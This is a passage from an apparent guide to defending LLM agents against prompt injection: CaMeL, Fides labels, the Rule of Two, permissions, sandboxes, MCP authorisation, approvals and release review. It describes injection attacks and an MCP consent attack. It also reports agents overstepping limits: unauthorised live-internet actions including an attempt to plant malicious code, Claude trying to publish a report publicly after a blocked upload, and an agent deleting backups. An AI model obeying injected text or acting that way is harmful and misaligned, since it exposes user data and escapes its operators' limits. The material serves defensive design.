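CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, combines a fixed plan with a quarantined model. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes its plan as a short Python program. If a shop manager asks for a summary of today's complaints to go to Julie, the program might be:

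```
complaints = read_complaints(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", complaints)
send_message("Julie", summary)
```

A separate piece of software runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. Here, `summary` depends on `complaints`, which strangers wrote and which contains customers' details. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it, so the third line would run only if Julie is allowed to read the complaints.

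*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee in two parts. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't create a new one, and no tool call that breaks a rule can run. This assumes that the user, the tool descriptions and the rules can be trusted. Even when the guarantee holds, untrusted text such as a complaint could make a summary false.

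CaMeL's protection also applies only within a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, each protected by CaMeL but without any data rules enabled. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, made a plan based on it and sent the email to the outside address.

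The researchers address the flaw by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The flaw therefore rarely led to a successful attack in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that CaMeL also needs the user's confirmation to proceed if the program turns out to be unsuitable, and doesn't make a new plan by itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to determine, before a program runs, where its data could go.

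### Labels that travel with the data

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes along. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). This is taint analysis at run time, applied to everything the agent reads. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y into z, the labels combine too:

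label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means the least restrictive label that respects both. If either input is untrusted, so is the result. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya's email to Alex contains sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has this label:

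{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the set, so the agent can't send him the reply without approval. The rule that prevents theft also prevents careless disclosures like this one, where nobody attacked the system.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks an integrity rule, a confidentiality rule, or both. The integrity rule allows an important action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. The confidentiality rule allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. This second rule limits the damage from an injection, but Costa and colleagues warn that it doesn't prevent injection by itself. An attacker might still make the agent send a message, but couldn't put secrets in it.

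A single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted, so Fides hides untrusted text in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. The planner can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the rules may block later actions. Using Sightline's estimates of which text a model used could make the labels less cautious, but Sightline occasionally misses text that the model did use.

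The guarantee depends on the labels and rules being correct, and on the user, planner and tools being trustworthy. It covers data that moves directly into a message or a file, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent visits one website for customers in debt and another for everyone else, the websites' owners can work out who is in debt, even though no message mentions it.

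### What the designs cost, and their designers' reply

Costa and colleagues tested several agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. The completion rates below are simple averages over the four applications. The counts of successful injections exclude cases that the researchers judged benign or wrongly scored.

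| Agent, using GPT-4o | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 152 |
| Planner that can't read untrusted results | 47% | 0 |
| Fides with its rules switched off | 61% | 21 |
| Ordinary planner with labels and rules | 42% | 0 |
| Fides with its rules switched on | 50% | 0 |

The second row is the closest to a fixed plan. The third adds a quarantined model but also lets the planner open variables and act on their contents, which is how 21 attacks succeeded. The test didn't limit the quarantined model to short answers.

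The result of zero excludes messages that the rules allowed and attacks that changed only the agent's text, so the attacks may still have had an effect.

The loss also varied widely around the average. Fides with its rules had a completion rate 16 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's on office tasks, but about 46 points lower in both banking and chat. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. The researchers judged that the agent had to see its results to choose its next action in about 43% of the banking and chat tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A team could estimate its own loss in advance by sorting its tasks in the same way.

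The main objection to structural designs is that they give up too much of what makes agents useful. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), largely the same Microsoft group, concede that rules of this kind have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. But they argue that the comparison is unfair because, in practice, companies make a person approve an undefended agent's important actions, and benchmarks ignore that work.

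With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, the same agent with labels needed 32.4, and Fides needed 18.8. A new version, Prudentia, tells the planner about the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. It finished 59.1% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

The reply works for companies that approve every important action, but not for a company that wants an unsupervised agent and accepts the risk. The count also assumes that people approve the right things, and Microsoft's testers found approval steps easy to get past. Prudentia makes some approvals riskier. If an email contains ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the whole email once and then do all ten without asking again. If the user misses a line hidden in white text, that mistake can affect every action that follows.

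*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line, where nobody can tell what a command will do just by reading it. Flowsh tracks which files and websites a command uses, holds back its changes to files, and asks for approval only if they break a rule. Compared with a permissive sandbox that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-type tasks and 22.5 on a programming benchmark, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. None of the study's 19 injection cases succeeded when Flowsh ran without any approvals.

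Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the cost of their version of CaMeL tended to fall as models improved, and was modest for the strongest models.

However, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, found that a command check modelled on CaMeL hardly changed the attack success rate. Another system, Progent, which limits tool calls to those a task needs, cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defence that measurably improved security was Meta-SecAlign, a trained model, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat it. INFUSE tested simplified adaptations and limits its conclusion to them. Still, the CaMeL result suggests that a team can build something that resembles CaMeL without getting its protection.

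### Which designs are in use

Labels are the most developed of these defenses. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that Fides was an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks the conversation as private, and the program then blocks it from posting to a public page.

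The current version has a risky default: it treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label them. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default. Until it does, a reviewer should check the label on every source of data.

GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results if a developer asks for them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental setting that enforces rules based on these labels. That setting doesn't yet cover every tool or other companies' servers.

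Google's agent for its Chrome browser borrows from the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL but provides a weaker guarantee. The planning model still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action, and Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. An attacker has far less opportunity to influence the critic than the planner. But the critic is also a model, so its veto makes an attack harder, not impossible.

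These announcements show what developers can switch on, not how many have done so. None of them describes a product that runs CaMeL itself.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A team can check whether it needs any of this in a few minutes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and says that an agent should have no more than two of them in one session unless a person supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
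- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The shop's assistant reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies, so it has all three. The team could take away any one of them by accepting messages only from people it trusts, which would be useless for customer support, by removing access to orders and payments, or by having an employee approve every refund and reply. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then read private files after the program has permanently cut off its outside communication.

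The rule is quick to apply but coarse, because it depends only on whether a property is present. Access to one customer's order counts the same as access to 20,000 customers' orders, and a $38 refund to the original payment card counts the same as a transfer to any account. Restricting the order lookup to the current customer therefore makes the assistant much safer without changing its score.

An agent can satisfy Meta's rule and still do harm. An assistant that reads outside email and company files but can't send anything has only two of the rule's properties, yet instructions injected through an email could still make its answers false. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in answers or an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

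Labels are more precise than the Rule of Two because they follow the data. In Microsoft's example of a coding assistant, an agent may work unsupervised on public or private code. The program intervenes only when the agent has read both an untrusted public report and private code, and then tries to post publicly. The Rule of Two would require supervision for the entire session.

### The redesigned support assistant

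Suppose the assistant's refund tool also accepts a bank account number, for customers whose card has expired. An attacker could then try to send other people's refunds to a new account. The shop wants to make this impossible for any email, however well written, while still letting software handle routine complaints. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar chatbot for a furniture shop, and suggest a fixed list of permitted requests and removing the customer's words before a model writes the answer. The shop can combine those ideas with a quarantined model:

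1. The customer logs in and sends the message through the shop's website, with any photographs attached. Anyone who emails instead gets a standard reply that asks them to do this.
2. Ordinary code loads the items that this customer has bought recently and numbers them.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the message. It returns one item number and one of five categories: damaged, missing, wrong item, question or other. Code rejects any other output and passes the case to an employee.
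4. For the first three categories, code checks the delivery record, the $100 limit and any earlier refunds. If everything is in order, it refunds the price paid, to the card that paid. If not, an employee takes over.
5. Code fills in a standard reply from the order record. For a question, it sends the help page for that item, and for "other" it says that an employee will answer.

The most important change is that the refund function no longer has a field for the destination. It reads the card from the payment record, so an account number in a message can't become the destination. A customer whose card has been closed has to add a new account on the website, where no model is involved. The employees' screen shouldn't have a destination field either, or an attacker could write a message that is classed as "other" and persuade an employee to redirect the refund.

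For a customer with three recent items, the model can return 15 combinations of item and category, and an attacker who controlled the model completely could only choose among those. The team can therefore check every combination with ordinary tests instead of estimating a success rate from hundreds of sample emails. The worst result is an undeserved refund of the price paid, once per item, which a customer could also get by lying to a human clerk.

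The model no longer writes to customers, so it can't tell anyone that a cracked lamp is safe, which was the most serious threat on the shop's list. It also no longer chooses its own actions, so the new assistant is an LLM-integrated application but not an agent. It can't do several things that the old one could:

- refund to a different card or account, even for an honest customer
- open a link to see photographs on another website
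- help somebody without a login, such as a person who received the lamp as a gift
- deal with two broken items in one message
- offer part of the money back because a parcel arrived too late for a birthday
- look up something else because of what the customer wrote
- answer a question that the help pages don't cover, or write a personal apology

Employees will have to handle these cases. Before committing to the design, the shop could run last month's emails through the third step, without issuing refunds, and count how many go to an employee. If one in ten do, the shop has given up little, but if six in ten do, the team could add categories for the most common requests, as long as the shop could tolerate any of the new answers being false.

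## Limiting permissions, network access and unattended actions

The redesigned refund function has no field for a bank account, but it still logs in to a payment service. If that login can pay any account, a bug elsewhere in the program or a stolen key could send money to an account the design was meant to exclude. The shop therefore has to limit what its program's logins, servers and network connections permit, and enforce those limits with ordinary code so that they hold whatever the model outputs. The limits matter even more if the new design would pass too many customers to employees and the shop keeps the original agent instead.

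### Whose authority the agent uses

Suppose the shop also gives its staff an assistant that answers questions using company files. To open a file, the assistant has to use an account that has permission.

**A shared service account** is the easiest option to set up, because several programs can use one login with access to every file. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* describes the usual problem. Alice is allowed to read only her own files, but the server that fetches files for her can read everyone's. Unless the server checks Alice's rights, she can ask for a colleague's payslip and get it. Such a server is called a confused deputy. The log records only the shared account, so it doesn't show that Alice made the request.

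Running the assistant under **the user's own account** prevents this, because the assistant can then open only what Alice could open herself. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents built by staff inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. But an outsider can still turn the assistant into a confused deputy by sending Alice hidden instructions, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. The assistant also gets all of Alice's rights, including permission to delete, although it only needs to read.

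**Giving the agent its own account** lets the shop limit it to read-only access, find its actions in the logs, and shut it off without locking anyone out. However, an agent that serves the whole staff needs access to everyone's files, so Alice could again use it to read a colleague's files.

The safest arrangement combines the last two, so that an action goes ahead only if both the agent and the current user have permission:

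permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

A support assistant may look up orders, but a customer may see only her own, so the assistant can look up only hers when acting for her. A hidden instruction can still make the assistant misuse the access it has. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems also separate what an agent may do from what the user actually asked for. For example, if Alice asks for a summary of one folder, the program could let the agent open only that folder.

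### How organisations set agents' permissions

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Agents used shared service accounts in 43% of their organisations and a person's identity in 31%. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity and 12% weren't sure. Organisations could report several arrangements, so the survey doesn't show which one they use for their most powerful agents.

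Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found that only 21% reported shared credentials or broad service accounts. The two surveys' questions differ, since a shared account can have narrow permissions. Okta sells products that manage agents' access, as does Aembit, which commissioned the first survey and helped write its questions.

In the Aembit survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often get more access than they need. Teleport (2026), another vendor, found 4.5 times as many security incidents at companies with over-privileged AI as at those that enforced tighter limits. Companies that limit access carefully probably take other precautions too, so this doesn't show that permissions caused the difference.

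Excess permissions are also common in ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. A fixed workflow doesn't use its extra permissions unless somebody changes it, but an agent might. Across 544 scenarios, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

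Telling the model which tools are powerful helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that this cut premature use of powerful tools by half to two-thirds on the larger models. Most models still used them after the ordinary tools had failed, so the program has to enforce limits on their use.

### Credentials that expire, and checks at each tool

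A short-lived credential limits the damage from theft. The Drift attacker used stolen tokens for at least ten days. If those tokens had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to keep stealing new ones. A narrow scope, meaning a short list of permitted actions, limits what a thief can do before the token expires.

*AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) describes a common mistake in which developers use a key with broad permissions to get a demonstration working, then leave it in place. Another mistake is to store short-lived tokens with the long-lived refresh token that a program exchanges for new ones, because a thief can then take both. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports that only 45% of surveyed organisations used short-lived credentials for agents.

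Valid credentials don't make every request legitimate, so each tool needs its own checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places to apply them. For the shop's original agent, they could work like this:

- **Tools on offer:** the model doesn't see the refund tool when a customer asks about opening hours.
- **Timing:** the program rejects a refund request until it has found the order.
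- **Arguments:** the program applies the ownership and price checks from the threat model.
- **Data returned:** the model sees the item and delivery date, but not the street address.
- **Delegation:** a second agent that only translates messages gets no tools.

Authorization checks limit the damage a mistaken or manipulated tool call can do. Developers often check the login but accept any identifier that comes with the request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a server that treats a shopping cart number as proof of identity, which lets anyone who guesses the number change the cart. The server should record which verified user each number belongs to and reject it from anyone else.

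### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

An agent that writes and runs code could do almost anything its computer allows. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections the code can reach, so a harmful command damages only what is inside. The usual mistakes are putting something valuable inside, such as a developer's home folder with saved passwords, and leaving the internet connection open.

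*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox allowed these connections, so the agents didn't have to escape from it.

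A list of permitted network destinations would have blocked most such actions. It also limits data theft and keeps the agent away from internal services like the one in the TicketOracle experiment. The program should send all traffic through a proxy, a separate server that rejects requests to any address not on the list. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends blocking private addresses and checking every redirect. It also warns that a domain name can point to a safe address during the check and an internal one moments later.

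The list fails if it includes a site that forwards requests, as in EchoLeak, or one where anybody can publish. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Many developers would have that site on their list. Another check stopped the upload.

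Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that someone has to configure each new capability, which tempts users to turn the sandbox off. The redesigned support assistant is easier to confine because it needs to reach only the model provider, the order database, and the payment and email services.

### Authorisation in MCP

An agent that uses outside tools also depends on how the tools' servers check permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026 version) makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover servers reached over the web, while a server on the user's computer takes its credentials from the environment, where other programs may also keep theirs.

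A web server that supports authorisation must accept only tokens meant for it and must not pass them to other services. The application should start with few permissions. If the server responds that an action needs more permissions, the application can request a new token with its existing permissions plus the missing ones. The shop should grant permission to track parcels on the delivery company's server, and its program should refuse any automatic request to add permission to change addresses.

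The rules also have to prevent a confused deputy that involves no language model. An MCP proxy server can connect many AI applications to one outside service, such as a file store, under a single identity. Model Context Protocol guidance describes the attack:

1. An employee connects a genuine application through the proxy and approves access to the file store.
2. The file store saves a cookie in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
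3. An attacker registers an application with the proxy and sends the employee a link.
4. The employee clicks the link. The file store recognises the cookie and skips its consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as the employee.

To stop this, the proxy must ask for consent separately for each application. Its consent page must name the application, list the permissions and show where the credentials will go.

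Companies can now avoid most consent pages with an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The Model Context Protocol project reports that Okta, Claude and Visual Studio Code support it. An administrator decides which servers each group of employees may use, and the employees' applications connect to those servers at login. The company can set and audit access in one place, but a mistake there affects the whole group.

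In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which required no authentication. Most of these unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. All 119 servers whose OAuth login the researchers could test had at least one flaw, but that group is not typical because they had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls.

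In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some of those may use another form of login. More seriously, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered shell command execution without access controls. Neither study shows whether the July rules have reduced these problems.

Developers still have work to do when they use a server that follows the MCP standard. The standard does not cover agent identity, delegation, audit or the authorisation of each request, according to *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an assessment by the security vendor Tigera. NIST is considering some of these questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*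 (Galluzzo, 2026).

### How often people approve without checking

When code can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, a company can require a person to approve the agent's actions. However, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off.

The largest test of whether approval works comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running most commands, and they approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

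Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at risk. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

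People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. They saw plain descriptions with amounts and recipients, and received only 18 requests, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result.

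Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved more of the unwanted actions when the agent asked:

| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people who had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
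| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Some of the gap arises because people who chose "never" didn't see the request. This can't explain the gap for the lounge pass, which 19 of all 35 people in the group (54%) approved. Setting a rule may have made them feel that the agent was already under control, though the study didn't test this.

### What deserves approval, and what to show

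RK suggests deciding which actions need a person's approval by how much damage they could do, not by how confident the model sounds. The frequency of requests also matters, because an employee who approves 50 routine refunds a day will probably stop reading them, but might look carefully at two unusual ones a week.

An approval request also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

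For a large refund, the employee should see the item, the price, the delivery record, earlier refunds and the customer's message. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should load this information from the shop's records, because a manipulated model could write a persuasive summary. The screen should also show the total refunded to that customer, because an attacker could split a large claim into small ones.

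Approval settings can also be too broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had permanently approved any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. Because Python can run other programs, this effectively approves almost any command.

Some actions don't need approval if the shop can delay or undo them:

| Action | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Refund of up to $100 to the original card | Hold it for a day, then pay automatically |
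| Refund above $100 | Have an employee approve it |
| Deletion of an order record | Hide the record for 30 days, then delete it |
| Customer data sent to an unknown website | Block it, even if someone approves |

If refunds are held for a day, staff who notice a fraud pattern can cancel every held refund at once, so no one has to judge each refund correctly on sight. However, all honest customers wait an extra day too, and the delay achieves nothing if no one is watching. Undoing an action is more convenient than delaying it, but the agent must not have permission to remove the means of undoing it. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the backups along with the database.

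### The most the shop can lose

The threat model allowed 20 refunds a day, which is too few for a shop with 50 valid claims a day. Suppose the shop allows 20 an hour instead, without a delay, and staff need an hour to notice an attack and stop it. The maximum loss is then $100 × 20 = $2,000. In general:

maximum loss = r × n × ⌈t / w⌉

Here r is the largest refund, n is the number of refunds allowed in any period of length w, and t is the time until someone stops the attack. The brackets mean rounding up, which is necessary because an attacker can use a whole hour's quota in the first minute.

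A low quota sends honest customers to an employee. If claims arrive at random, with an average of a per period, the share that finds the quota used up follows a standard queueing formula, Erlang B:

share delayed = (aⁿ / n!) / Σ (aᵏ / k!), for k from 0 to n

With 50 claims spread over a ten-hour day, a is 5 for an hour and 1.25 for 15 minutes:

| Largest refund | Quota | Time to stop an attack | Maximum loss | Honest claims that wait for an employee |
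|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 an hour | 1 hour | $2,000 | Almost none |
| $50 | 20 an hour | 1 hour | $1,000 | All those above $50 |
| $100 | 10 an hour | 1 hour | $1,000 | 2%, or one a day |
| $100 | 5 an hour | 1 hour | $500 | 28%, or 14 a day |
| $100 | 20 an hour | 15 minutes | $2,000 | Almost none |
| $100 | 5 every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | $500 | 0.7%, or one every three days |
| $100 | 20 an hour | 5 hours | $10,000 | Almost none |

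Faster detection alone doesn't help, because the attacker may already have used the hour's quota. Combining it with a shorter period cuts the maximum loss to $500 and delays far fewer customers than a limit of five an hour. Real claims come in bursts, for example after a bad batch of lamps, so the shop should check these percentages against its own records.

Detection and response may take longer than an hour. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58% of organisations said they took five hours or longer. The shop could switch off automatic refunds at night so that an attack can't continue until morning.

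An hourly limit on refunds caps the losses from repeated fraud and runaway loops, but only if the software counts correctly. If the count resets on the hour, the system can issue 20 refunds of $100 at 1:59 and 20 more at 2:00, for a loss of $4,000 within minutes. If two servers keep separate counts, the maximum doubles. A limit per customer doesn't cap the total if an attacker can open many accounts. Requiring approval doesn't lower the maximum either, since an employee might approve every request.

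The same calculation applies to data. If the original agent can look up 60 orders an hour for anyone, an attacker could take 60 customers' addresses in the first hour. The shop can't get an address back once it has leaked, so the order lookup needs the ownership check as well as a quota.

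## Deciding on release and reviewing again after changes

Suppose the shop keeps the original agent, but customers must log in, order lookups return only the customer's own orders, and the program allows at most five automatic refunds every 15 minutes. If staff can stop an attack within 15 minutes, refund fraud can cost the shop at most $500. Someone must then decide whether customers may use the agent, and that decision may change when the provider next updates the model.

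### What the decision rests on

Whoever decides should have five things in writing:

| What is needed | What the shop has | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| A current threat model | A table of threats, checked this week against the inventory | A tool or credential missing from the table |
| Test results with their uncertainty | Undeserved refunds in 3 of 300 trials | A range that extends above the agreed threshold |
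| A bound on the worst loss | $500 per refund attack, and no access to other customers' data | A limit that exists only in the prompt |
| An owner for the remaining risk | The head of customer service | An owner who can't pay for the loss or stop the feature |
| A way to switch features off | A setting that disables refunds | A switch that nobody has tried |

The team should choose its pass/fail threshold before it sees the evaluation results. The April 2026 text of *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), requires safety evaluations with defined pass/fail thresholds but lets each organisation set the numbers.

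Suppose the shop will accept undeserved refunds for at most 2% of manipulative emails. Three undeserved refunds in 300 trials is a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could easily be above 2%. The team needs more trials with new emails. Nine in 900 would also be 1%, but the interval would be 0.5% to 1.9%, and that result would pass.

At its strictest level, the same chapter requires a failed test to block the release automatically unless someone from a list chosen in advance approves an exception and writes down the business reason. A small company can copy this at almost no cost. It should also count the exceptions, because people can get used to approving them, just as Claude Code's users got used to approving commands. If half of all releases need an exception, the threshold is no longer an effective check on releases.

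The off switch should work on each tool separately, so that staff can stop refunds while the assistant keeps answering questions. A switch that only hides the chat window would let the program keep paying claims already in its queue. The $500 bound assumes a 15-minute response, so the team should time a drill with the employees who would be on duty. Those employees also need a way to handle 50 claims a day by hand, or they will hesitate to use the switch.

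### Findings that nobody can close

After developers fix a penetration tester's finding, the tester usually tries the attack again and closes the finding if the attack fails. This is unreliable for a finding such as "a persuasive email gets an undeserved refund", because the attack works only some of the time. Suppose a new prompt cuts the success rate from 3% to 1%. A single repeat of the attack would probably fail, but it would probably have failed before the change too.

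The team should first separate what code can remove from what it can't. Removing the account-number field, for example, rules out refunds to a stranger's bank account, and an ordinary test can confirm it. The model's tendency to believe a good story will remain. The team should record it as an accepted risk, never as fixed, with these details:

- the measured rate, its interval, the date and the model version
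- the largest loss that the code allows
- the person who accepted the risk
- a date on which the acceptance expires, perhaps six months away
- a result that would reopen the finding sooner, such as ten undeserved refunds in a month

The owner should be the person whose budget pays for the refunds. A security specialist can explain the risk but has no good way to judge whether faster service is worth $500. Lowering the rate further may also do more harm than good. A filter that stopped half of the remaining attacks but sent 6% of honest claims to an employee would delay three customers a day.

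The shop can accept a risk to its own money more easily than a risk to its customers, who had no part in the decision. It shouldn't accept even a rare leak of other people's addresses if an ownership check can prevent it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard (EN 304 223), acknowledges that AI systems carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. It requires developers who can't resolve a threat to tell the organisation that operates the system, which must then tell its users. The shop fills both roles, so it would have to tell its customers. A notice that it never asks for card details by email would help them more than a warning about prompt injection.

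### Changes that should reopen the review

A release decision applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools, data and permissions. Several of these can change while the application's code stays the same:

| Change | Example at the shop | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider moves a model name to a new release | All attack tests and honest emails |
| Prompt | A manager adds "be generous to loyal customers" | The refund tests |
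| Tool or tool description | The delivery company rewords a description on its MCP server | The check of action pairs, and attacks that use the tool |
| Retrieval source | The assistant starts to search customer reviews as well as help pages | The list of who can write into the prompt, and attacks through the reviews |
| Permission | The payment key gains the right to pay new accounts | The calculation of the worst loss |
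| Supplier feature | A help-desk update adds a button that drafts replies | The inventory, and the questions to the supplier |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* also lists a change in the context of use as an event that should trigger an audit. The shop would need one if it started selling $3,000 sofas to hotels. The assistant would be the same, but attackers would have more to gain and a wrong answer could cost a customer more.

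A reopened review can repeat only part of the original. Staff may correct the help pages every day, and if every correction required a full test, they would soon stop making them. A sensible rule is to review when a new source is added or a new group of people can edit an existing one, and to let routine edits through.

A manager who changes the prompt in a separate program may not know that a review exists. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires, even for low-risk systems, version control of prompt templates, tool definitions and lists of permitted actions, and an approved review before each change goes live. ETSI requires teams to reconsider threats whenever they add or change a setting, but only recommends logging prompt changes.

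### Pinning a model version

Pinning a model means requesting a specific version instead of a general name that the provider can move to a new release. Pinning lets the team change one thing at a time, so if the attack success rate rises after a prompt edit, the new prompt is the likely cause.

*Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, advises organisations to cover version changes in the supplier's contract. The supplier should number its versions, describe what changed, give notice before withdrawing one, and let customers stay on the old version until they have finished moving. A bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept a supplier's standard terms, which it can compare with those of other suppliers before choosing one.

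Abraham and Bucknall found that even while a version is available, customers can't confirm that its identifier leads to that version. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* calls for logs that record the exact identifier the provider returned, or that it returned none. If a provider reveals too little for a high-assurance system, the system should stop or wait for explicit approval.

Eventually the provider withdraws the version. Suppose the shop's provider gives 60 days' notice, and testing and a gradual release take two weeks each. If someone reads the notice when it arrives, the shop has about a month to fix any problems found in testing.

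After the shutdown, the shop can't return to the old model if the new one causes problems. Its fallback has to be a second model that it has already tested, or staff who handle claims by hand. If the team switches back before the shutdown, it should restore the old prompt and settings along with the old model, since wording that suits one model may work badly with another.

Staying on an old version isn't always safer, because its weaknesses remain and attackers have more time to find emails that exploit them.

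### Releasing in stages

A new version can start in shadow mode, where it reads real messages but the program doesn't carry out any of its tool calls. Employees compare its decisions with those of the current version. The shop could then move 5% of customers to the new version, then 25%, and then everyone.

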